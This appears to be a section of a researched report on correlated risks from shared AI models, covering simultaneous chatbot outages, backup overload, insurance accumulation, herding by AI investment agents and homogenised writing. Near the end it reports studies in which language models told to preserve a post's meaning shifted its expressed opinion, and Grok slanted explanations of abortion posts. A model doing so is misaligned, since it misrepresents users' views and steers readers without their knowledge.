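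Most incidents are partial, so full outages overlap much less. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. At those rates, both would be down at the same time by chance for about 11 minutes a year. Overlaps among three services are rarer still, though Love's *AI meltdown* describes one in June 2024 that involved ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity.

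The start times are more informative. Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart. At Anthropic's January rate of 24 incidents a month, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is under 1%. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, a much less striking gap. If OpenAI has 14 incidents a month, the chance of at least one in any given three-hour period is between 5% and 6%. In July, OpenAI had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), and at that rate the chance rises to about 12%.

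OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with the outages overlapping by chance, because the company has had routing faults on days when its rivals were working normally. It traced one such fault, in July, to a configuration update that was incompatible with one of its internal services.

### A shared supplier

Claude and Grok have a known link in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity there from Musk's SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole of one data centre. On 3 September SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis compute centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute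 partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic attributed its own failure to an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier.

This is good circumstantial evidence, but neither company has confirmed the link. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so the fault would have to be in something both sets of machines share, such as power or a network connection. Anthropic also gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could explain why some Claude models kept working.

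There is much less reason to think that a fault at a shared supplier affected OpenAI that morning. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and the networking company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. Status pages can miss faults, but OpenAI has blamed outside suppliers for earlier problems, and in September it mentioned only the routing error. OpenAI (2025) attributed errors on its websites in November 2025 to a networking provider's faulty update, which did not affect its API or mobile apps. OpenAI (2026) blamed an outage of almost seven hours on 23 July 2026 on failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider.

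If the Memphis explanation is right, a deployer that paid both Anthropic and SpaceXAI as a precaution relied on one site for part of each service. A register of suppliers would show this only if it also listed the suppliers' own suppliers.

### Did users overload ChatGPT?

ITPro reported that some users on X suggested people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT failed last, which fits that explanation. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and nobody has published traffic figures that show a surge. OpenAI could settle the question by checking whether requests after 13:23 rose well above the usual level for a Thursday morning.

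This explanation is less convincing for ChatGPT, which has so many more users than Claude that its traffic would probably have risen only moderately even if every Claude user had switched. Codex is more likely to have been overloaded this way. Anthropic has a larger share of business spending than OpenAI, so programmers leaving Claude's coding tools could have added a lot to Codex's load.

A routing error can also combine with a surge, because it can leave a service unable to take on more users. OpenAI (2026) reported that a routing change on 14 July sent web traffic to too small a part of the available capacity, and requests failed for about 40 minutes.

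Overload after a failure is well documented within a single company. In another July incident, OpenAI lost one copy of a regional database during maintenance, and the remaining capacity could not handle the full load. Requests slowed or failed. This made the cache, which stores recent answers to reduce the database's work, less effective and increased the load further.

### Why a backup fails when everyone needs it

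Suppose that two services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 125. If one fails and a share $s$ of its traffic moves to the other, the second service receives

$$100+100s$$

requests a second. It is full when a quarter of the traffic moves. If 60% moves, it receives 160 requests and has to turn away 35 of them, or 22%. Some of those belong to its own regular customers, who had nothing to do with the first service. If two services of this size fail and leave only a third, one in eight of their users is enough to fill it.

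Software that automatically repeats failed requests prolongs the trouble. If nobody gives up, the 35 rejected requests a second become a queue of 21,000 after ten minutes. If the first service then recovers and takes back all its users, the backup still needs another 14 minutes to clear the queue, because it can handle only 25 extra requests a second. OpenAI had a related failure in June 2026, when one internal service kept opening new connections to a shared system and used up capacity that other services needed (OpenAI, 2026). The failure disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and part of the API.

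A deployer that ignores users switching services during an outage will therefore overestimate how reliable its backup is. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If the backup instead fails 30% of the time when the main service is down, that overlap rises to about 26 hours a year, even if each service still has 99% uptime.

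Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without it. This is a good way to find missing accounts, incompatible software and instructions that work with only one model. But a single deployer adds almost nothing to the backup's load, so a successful test on an ordinary day is weak evidence that the backup will work when thousands of others switch too. Reserved capacity gives better protection, as does a downloaded model on the deployer's own machines, which other companies' traffic can't overload, but both cost money even when idle.

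### An outage and a wrong answer

The September failures were easy to notice because users could see the error messages, and Anthropic posted its first notice within about three minutes. A shared error of judgement may produce no error message and so go unnoticed for longer. For example, the pymetrics models screened applicants for four years before outside researchers compared the results across employers.

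Suppose 1,000 deployers each use the same model for 1,000 decisions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. A three-hour outage delays 125,000 decisions, and every deployer knows which ones. If the model instead stays up but gets 0.5% of decisions wrong because of a shared fault, it makes 450,000 wrong decisions in 90 days. Each deployer gets about five of these a day, mixed in with 995 correct decisions that look the same.

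Buying access to a second model helps with the outage if that model has spare capacity. It helps with the wrong decisions only if the deployer regularly compares the two models' answers, because otherwise nothing prompts anyone to switch. Even after a developer repairs the model, the wrong decisions stay in force until someone finds and reverses them.

### Why insurers worry about shared models

Deployers might try to insure themselves against such losses. An insurer can cover rare losses because few of its customers normally suffer them in the same year. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. It expects 100 claims a year, which cost $10 million in total. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about ten claims, so $13 million is enough in nearly every year.

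If the correlation between any two policies' claims is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 100 claims, as large as the expected number. Doubling the number of policies to 20,000 would cut the standard deviation from 10% of expected claims to 7% if claims were independent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at about 100%. In the extreme case, one fault causes all 10,000 customers to claim together once a century. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion ready for the year it happens.

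Insurers call this build-up of exposure to a single event "accumulation". For hurricanes and earthquakes, they can limit it by selling policies in many different places. Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses), argued in a 2026 paper that AI failures lack such clear boundaries of place and time. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. An insurer with customers in Toronto and Tokyo has not spread this risk if the customers in both cities use the same model.

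In November 2026, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St.Gallen similarly warned that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries (University of St.Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). An insurer that counted policyholders by the brand of AI they use would miss hidden connections like the probable link between Claude and Grok.

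Gallagher Re also argues that existing insurance policies often don't address losses from made-up answers, discriminatory models or contaminated training data. Developers often limit their liability by contract, which leaves the deployer to pay. Some insurers have started to sell separate AI policies to cover these losses.

Zurich sells insurance and Gallagher Re earns money by arranging it, so buyers have reason to be a little sceptical when the two firms describe gaps in existing cover. Their point about accumulation is more credible, partly because it follows from simple arithmetic and partly because it gives insurers a reason to sell less cover or charge more for it. Any estimate of how likely a very large shared loss is remains a guess.

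The September outages do little to improve that guess. Business interruption policies often pay only after a waiting period of several hours, so an outage of about three hours may have led to few claims. A shared error of judgement could cost an insurer more, because the claims might arrive years later, after it had sold many more policies to users of the same model.

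## Banks and investors that rely on the same models

When an investor sells an asset, its price falls for everyone else who holds it. If many investors follow similar AI models, they may all sell at once and turn modest bad news into a large fall in prices. Central banks have warned of this since at least 2024. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and some of it suggests that automatic selling rules matter more than shared models.

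### How sensible sales add up

Suppose ten asset managers each hold $20 billion of shares, and every $10 billion of net sales lowers share prices by 1%. The government then publishes disappointing economic figures.

1. All ten managers use the same model, which reads the figures and advises each of them to sell $2 billion of shares.
2. Their combined sales of $20 billion lower prices by 2%.
3. To limit clients' losses, each manager also has an automatic rule to sell $0.5 billion for every 1% that prices fall. The 2% fall triggers another $10 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 1%.
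4. That fall triggers $5 billion of sales and a further fall of 0.5%, and so on.

Each round is half the size of the one before, so prices end up 4% lower. If the first fall is $d$, and each 1% fall triggers enough sales to cause a further fall of $k$%, the total fall is

$$\frac{d}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. Here $d$ is 2% and $k$ is 0.5. If $k$ were 0.8, the same news would lower prices by 10%. At 1 or above, the selling would go on until new buyers appeared or the managers ran out of shares.

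Each manager acted reasonably. The figures were bad news, a limit on losses protects clients, and a manager who held on would have lost more than those who sold.

The managers act alike for two reasons: the shared model causes the first sales, and the automatic rules cause the rest. Suppose that with ten separate models, six managers would sell $2 billion each and four would buy $2 billion each, so that net sales would be only $4 billion. The total fall in prices would then be:

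| | All ten have the automatic rule | Five have it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Ten separate models | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Separate models help a lot in this example because the advice is about whether to hold shares at all. If the shared model instead advised everyone to sell bank shares and buy technology shares, technology shares would become crowded, but the market as a whole would hardly move.

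Long before language models existed, markets fell when investors that traded by formula sold at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives the example of October 1987, when institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that called for selling as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that traded by mathematical rules and held similar shares also sold together.

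### The European Central Bank's simulated fund

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), found more complicated behaviour than one might expect from copies of the same language model, which could be assumed to act identically and so make such falls worse. This account follows their summary, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

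In the simulation, several AI agents have money in a mutual fund, and each decides whether to stay or redeem (withdraw its money). If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the agents do. If the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody needs to. In between, it makes sense for each agent to do what the others do, as in a bank run.

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with language model agents. Q-learning agents, which resemble some trading algorithms, learn by trial and error which action has produced the highest rewards. The language models read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

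The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. If an agent gives its latest payoff the same weight as its previous estimate, one bad result cuts its estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, so an agent that never experiments keeps redeeming. A hiring algorithm may likewise never try a candidate it underrated.

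The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different choices. Anand and colleagues analysed the models' written reasoning and found that the models predicted different behaviour from the other investors. The instructions gave no basis for choosing between two reasonable answers.

The simple Q-learning agents herded, but identical language models did not always act alike. This is good evidence against the claim that AI investors must herd, but language models can still cause problems, because a fund manager who cannot predict redemptions has trouble deciding how much cash to keep. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' expectations converged and they took the same action, while the Q-learning agents did not respond to the information.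 Anand and colleagues suggest providing such information as a remedy for unpredictability, but acting alike helps the fund only if the models all decide to stay invested.

Disagreement between copies may also matter less in a large market. If a million agents each have a 60% chance of selling and decide independently, about 600,000 of them will sell, give or take 500 or so. Their shared tendency would move the price even though nobody could predict a single agent's choice.

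### Do different models trade alike?

*Ex Machina* tested a situation with no clear right answer, but models in markets usually have data to interpret, and they may interpret it in the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested each of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in how far the price was from the asset's underlying value, how the price had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought.

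Some agreement between models is useful, since traders who notice that an asset is too cheap push its price back up by buying it. The analysis therefore focused on trades that did not correct the price in this way. These trades were more strongly correlated between more capable models, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same developer. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers.

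When models make correlated trades, investors get less protection from spreading their money across them, just as correlated errors limit the gain from averaging forecasts. If the trades of any two models have a correlation of 0.48, splitting money equally among eight models reduces the variance by about 46% compared with using one, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 52%. Eight models with uncorrelated trades would reduce it by 87.5%.

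### Wealth managed by AI agents

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a more detailed simulation of a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent assesses the market, decides how to adjust the client's portfolio and makes the trades. Most of the advice is about which shares to hold, not whether to hold shares at all.

The agents also check risk automatically every day. Half of them sell shares when the market becomes more volatile. Separately, 30% halve the client's shareholdings if the portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. Clients consult their agents more often after large price moves, which adds to trading on the busiest days.

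Kohli used 33 years of daily returns on 20 large American companies and based the models' popularity on measured market shares. Among consumers, the most popular chatbot accounted for 80.5% of use. Other settings were hypothetical, including the share of the market that agents manage, which Kohli varied from 1% to 15%.

The main measure is how far the agents' own trades lower the market over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The losses grow more slowly than adoption because Kohli assumed, in line with research on real markets, that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. This assumption also prevents the chain of sales from growing without limit, as it could in the example of the ten managers.

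To isolate the effect of automation, Kohli compared these agents with a traditional robo-adviser that gave the same advice but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The always-on agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's, though the margin of error is wide.

A regulator watching ordinary volatility would probably miss the problem, because annual volatility was 19.5% without any agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market.

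### When sharing a model matters

Kohli also calculated how many independent investors would produce the same variety of views as the agents. For a very large number of agents, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho+(1-\rho)H]}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the variation in advice that is specific to each client, which Kohli set at 0.4, and $\rho$ is again 0.48. $H$ measures concentration as the sum of the developers' squared market shares, which is 0.66 for the consumer figures. The result is 2.0, so millions of clients have about as many independent opinions as two people. With a huge number of equally popular developers, the result would still be only 3.5.

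This hardly affected the size of market-wide falls. When agents with similar views all bought one share, they sold others to fund the purchase, so most of their trades cancelled out across the market. The automatic rules, by contrast, made agents sell everything at once.

Concentration mattered much more when only one developer's model received false information. Kohli gave the agents five days of misleadingly bad news about the whole market. When the news reached only the dominant developer's model, used by 80% of agents, the market fell by 1.05%. The market fell by 0.67% when the affected developer had a 40% share, and by 0.19% when that developer was one of ten equally popular ones. When the false news reached every model, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the developers' shares.

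These results make the finding about concentration look less general. Shared views do little harm in the simulation largely because Kohli assumed that they mostly concern which shares to hold. If real models often advised clients to sell shares and hold cash, the market would behave more like the one in the misinformation test, where the size of the affected developer mattered a lot. How much automation matters also depends on how many agents have selling rules, which nobody has measured.

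The results also call for caution because the simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, although Kohli based the correlation between their views on tests of real models. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and who might reduce the fall in prices by buying cheap shares or worsen it by selling first.

Kohli also replayed real share prices from seven periods of market stress, with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the 20 companies' shares had fallen by 39.7% from peak to trough, and the agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, the agents pushed prices down by as much as 6% during the decline, but the lowest point was about 1.5 percentage points higher than without them, because they had sold early and started buying again before the market reached the bottom. In this simulation,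 AI-managed wealth was therefore most dangerous in fast crashes.

### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, with agents managing 5% of the total. The table gives the change in the worst five-day falls caused by the agents:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular developers | No clear change |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
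| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Giving agents different thresholds for automatic selling | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The random changes made agents trade constantly, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3 percentage points of return a year. Combining the last three remedies had no measurable cost to clients and reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70%, depending on the assumptions Kohli used.

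The best remedy depends on the selling rule. Varying the thresholds worked much better than slowing the trades for rules that respond to volatility (a 65% reduction against 19%), because slower trading does not change the volatility that all the agents see. Slower trading worked better for rules that respond to a client's losses (34% against 8%), because those clients already reached their limits at different times, as some held more shares than others.

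A wealth manager could adopt different thresholds for its own clients, but it cannot easily tell whether its rules match its competitors'. A regulator would not learn much from developers' market shares either. Across 240 simulated economies, the concentration of developers essentially did not predict the size of the agents' worst falls. An index based on the agents' total trading, share prices and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation, and Kohli describes a way to calculate it without pooling client data.

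### What central banks warn of

Financial authorities put more emphasis on shared models than Kohli does. In an early ECB warning, *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024), Leitner, Singh and colleagues wrote that widespread adoption might increase herding and that concentration among suppliers could make some firms too big to fail. Kohli cites several official publications for similar concerns, including the Bank of England's April 2025 report *Financial stability in focus*.

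*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of these warnings. It was written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The report ranks the features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or more severe. It puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few suppliers second, the similarity of models third and speed fifth. In Kohli's simulation, however, the agents' fast, automatic trading deepened market-wide falls more than similar views did. The two findings differ partly because of how similarity is defined, since firms can also share the models they use to measure risk, and those models trigger much of the automatic selling.

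In a later summary, Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that investors may trust a model too much while it does well and then abandon it all at once when someone finds a flaw, a danger that does not appear in Kohli's simulation. Investors would then rush to sell whatever the model had recommended, even if it had never recommended selling. Funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell would be especially exposed, as would investors who had borrowed to buy. Cecchetti and colleagues' proposals include higher capital and liquidity requirements, more use of circuit breakers (which pause trading when prices fall too fast), and rules making AI suppliers bear some of the losses. Anand and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers. Kohli agrees that markets need them but notes that they act only after much of the selling has happened.

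In November 2026, the ECB returned to the subject with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper warns that institutions can face shared risks even if they use the same technology for different tasks. For example, a fault in one base model could disrupt one bank's fraud checks and another's credit scoring on the same day, even if neither bank trades anything.

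Some official warnings about AI concern investment and share prices rather than reliance on the same models. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists the sustainability of AI investment among its main concerns. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions dependence on a few suppliers, but also warns that AI companies' share prices rely on very ambitious profit forecasts. Those prices could collapse even if no two investors used the same model.

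### What financial firms already do with AI

Banks have adopted AI much faster than they have given it control of money. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Cecchetti and colleagues note that banks most often use AI for tasks like customer support and fraud detection. Asset managers mainly use it to help people make decisions.

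Herding remains a risk when humans approve the trades, since ten people who accept the same advice sell as much as ten agents. But approval slows the process and gives someone a chance to object. Ordinary investors may be less cautious. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with their portfolios.

These figures do not measure how much of the market AI agents manage. The 5% of asset managers in the survey could hold much more or much less than 5% of all shares, so the survey cannot confirm the 5% that Kohli assumed. The ECB's research bulletin reports that algorithms based on machine learning already account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure doesn't show how many firms share an algorithm, or whether any of the algorithms use language models.

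Researchers do not seem to have traced any market fall to investors sharing an AI model. The real-world examples come from Kohli, who uses cases involving older trading rules and says data on AI agents' trades do not yet exist at scale. The Bank of England is simulating AI herding and sell-offs but sees no evidence yet that firms use advanced AI in ways that endanger the whole financial system, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

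The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because such a fall would be hard to recognise. Exchanges can see who sold and when, but they would also need to know which model each seller had relied on and who would have sold anyway on the same bad news. European authorities have seen a simpler kind of disruption, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Europe abruptly lost access to both models, as the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, pointed out in October.

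## Writing and ideas that grow more alike

When many people take advice from the same model, their writing can become more alike. This happens more slowly than shared advice moves a market, which can take only hours, and it is harder to notice because each person's work may improve even as the group's work becomes less varied. Several experiments have found this pattern, but it is uncertain how much variety people lose in everyday use, partly because common measures can exaggerate how similar texts are.

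### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One had no AI help, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five ideas. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas. Of the writers offered ideas, 88% requested at least one.

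Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, which here meant roughly whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. They did not know which writers had received ideas. Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. The table shows the changes compared with the group that had no AI help:

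| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The 0.87-point increase in similarity is about 11% of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Writers who had scored as less creative on a word test beforehand gained the most in quality, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

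Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Suppose 100 writers each pick one of 100 plots at random. Together they will use about 63 different plots. If a model steers them all towards the 20 plots that readers like best, each story may improve, but together the writers will use at most 20 plots. No writer has a reason to give up the better plot, just as neither firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has a reason to give up the shared algorithm.

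The experiment may overstate the loss because GPT-4 received the same prompt for every request on a topic. Real users write their own prompts and can ask for changes.

How much a model makes people's writing alike also depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had 38 writers produce 300 short essays, some alone, some with GPT-3 and some with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The passages that people wrote themselves were as varied as in the essays written alone, so the added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

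### What the combined studies show

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Work by people with AI help was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than work by people without it, but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

The diversity estimate is based on only six results from four studies with 1,017 people, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser. Leaving out one outlier reduces the loss to 0.66. The gain in creativity stops being statistically significant when certain studies are left out.

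*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) attributes the two figures to 379 experimental conditions, but Holzner and colleagues report 127 results in all. It also describes the loss as three times the gain, but that comparison means little because one figure is relative to the usual spread in creativity ratings and the other to the usual spread in similarity scores.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also reports that product ideas from AI were less varied than people's ideas in all five datasets it covers, though the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. This loss of variety may grow as a collection gets larger. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev that found human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

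### Similar answers from different models

Using a different model from everyone else may not restore much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

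Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. These requests had no right answer, but different models also often give the same wrong answer to questions that do have one.

### What similarity scores miss

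The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. But "time is a river" has three words in common with "time is a thief" and none with "the years flow like water", which expresses much the same idea. Jiang and colleagues therefore used embeddings, as Doshi and Hauser had. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

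$$\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

Embeddings also pick up topic, length and style, so two answers to the same request get a high similarity score even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured this with Jiang's data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Answers to unrelated requests had a typical similarity of 0.11. Answers that gave different ideas for the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. So the models repeat themselves, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

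Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. This figure alone doesn't show a loss of variety because, as with correlated errors, the result depends on the baseline. People have used the river metaphor since ancient Greece, and nobody has measured how often they would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

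Text length alone can create a false trend toward more similar writing. Liu had concluded that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) reanalysed about six million comments, compared only those of similar length, and found that the effect disappeared.

### Changes in speech and published writing

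Some of the best evidence outside the laboratory comes from podcasts. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed unscripted speech in 824,634 episodes. To predict how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT, they used other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve", a word early GPT models used often, rose to about 44% above the prediction between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below, perhaps because people recognised it as an AI word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels.

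Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used a particular word for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

A widely used model can evidently change the words people choose. This does not mean that people speak more alike overall, since someone who starts to say "delve" as well as "explore" has expanded their vocabulary.

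In published writing, style seems to have changed more than content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. The changes in style can be very small. According to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), AI-assisted papers from outside the United States moved closer to American style by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024.

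Heavier use could have a larger effect. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), one model rewrote a whole set of research abstracts. This weakened the traces of the writers' native languages more than the arrival of language models had. This result is an upper limit on the current effect, because not all researchers use AI, and those who do seldom have it rewrite everything.

### Getting variety back

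If the loss of variety comes partly from giving everyone the same prompt, varying the prompts should help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and attributed the loss more to uniform deployment than to AI itself. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving the model a different author biography for each text cut the average similarity of its fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. The AI texts were then more varied than human texts in the same genre.

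Schaeffer and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked for originality in the prompt. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Developers and deployers could add such instructions to their products so users would not have to. But if they all added the same instruction, their products might converge on a new set of common answers.

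Mixing people and AI can also increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), human-only, AI-only and mixed networks produced successive rounds of stories. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but lost variety over time, while the mixed network gained variety and finished with the most. By contrast, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that three model families each produced less variety than every group of people tested. The paper favours having people come up with ideas first and then using AI to refine them.

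*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tried few set-ups, which makes the disagreement easier to understand. A writer who receives one fixed suggestion is in a very different position from one who exchanges drafts with both people and models.

### Small shifts in opinion

A model can also push many people's writing in the same direction, even if their opinions remain as varied as before. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts from human texts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the meaning, then used automated classifiers to score the opinion in each text before and after. The models generally shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against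 atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted them in similar directions.

This part of the research tested real models on real texts, but it did not test whether readers changed their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to simulate that. In each round, people combine their original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's edited posts. Let $\lambda$ be the weight people give their original opinion, and suppose each edit keeps a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own neutral point. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from one round of editing multiplied by

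$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100, the average is 40, and each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way towards 60. One round of editing moves the average by 2 points. If people give their original opinion a weight of 10%, the average eventually moves by about 9.5 points. With a weight of 50%, it moves by 1.8 points, so the network does not amplify the shift.

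Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on how one Google model had changed the texts. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round. The simulation assumes that these users accept every edit, which may be close to the truth. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults could edit AI-written paragraphs to reflect their views, but they did so only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were small. The simulation's assumption about how much readers are influenced by what they see is much less certain, and nobody has measured the combined effect on a real platform.

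A deployer's instructions can also introduce a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok on 78 posts about abortion, using X's published instructions for explaining posts. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

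### When sameness is useful

Uniform writing can be easier to read. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers found AI-improved scientific passages easier to understand and more exciting than the originals. A hospital would also welcome discharge notes that all list medicines in the same order. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* notes that AI can improve weaker work while making everyone's work more alike, which may suit an employer that mainly wants better routine work.

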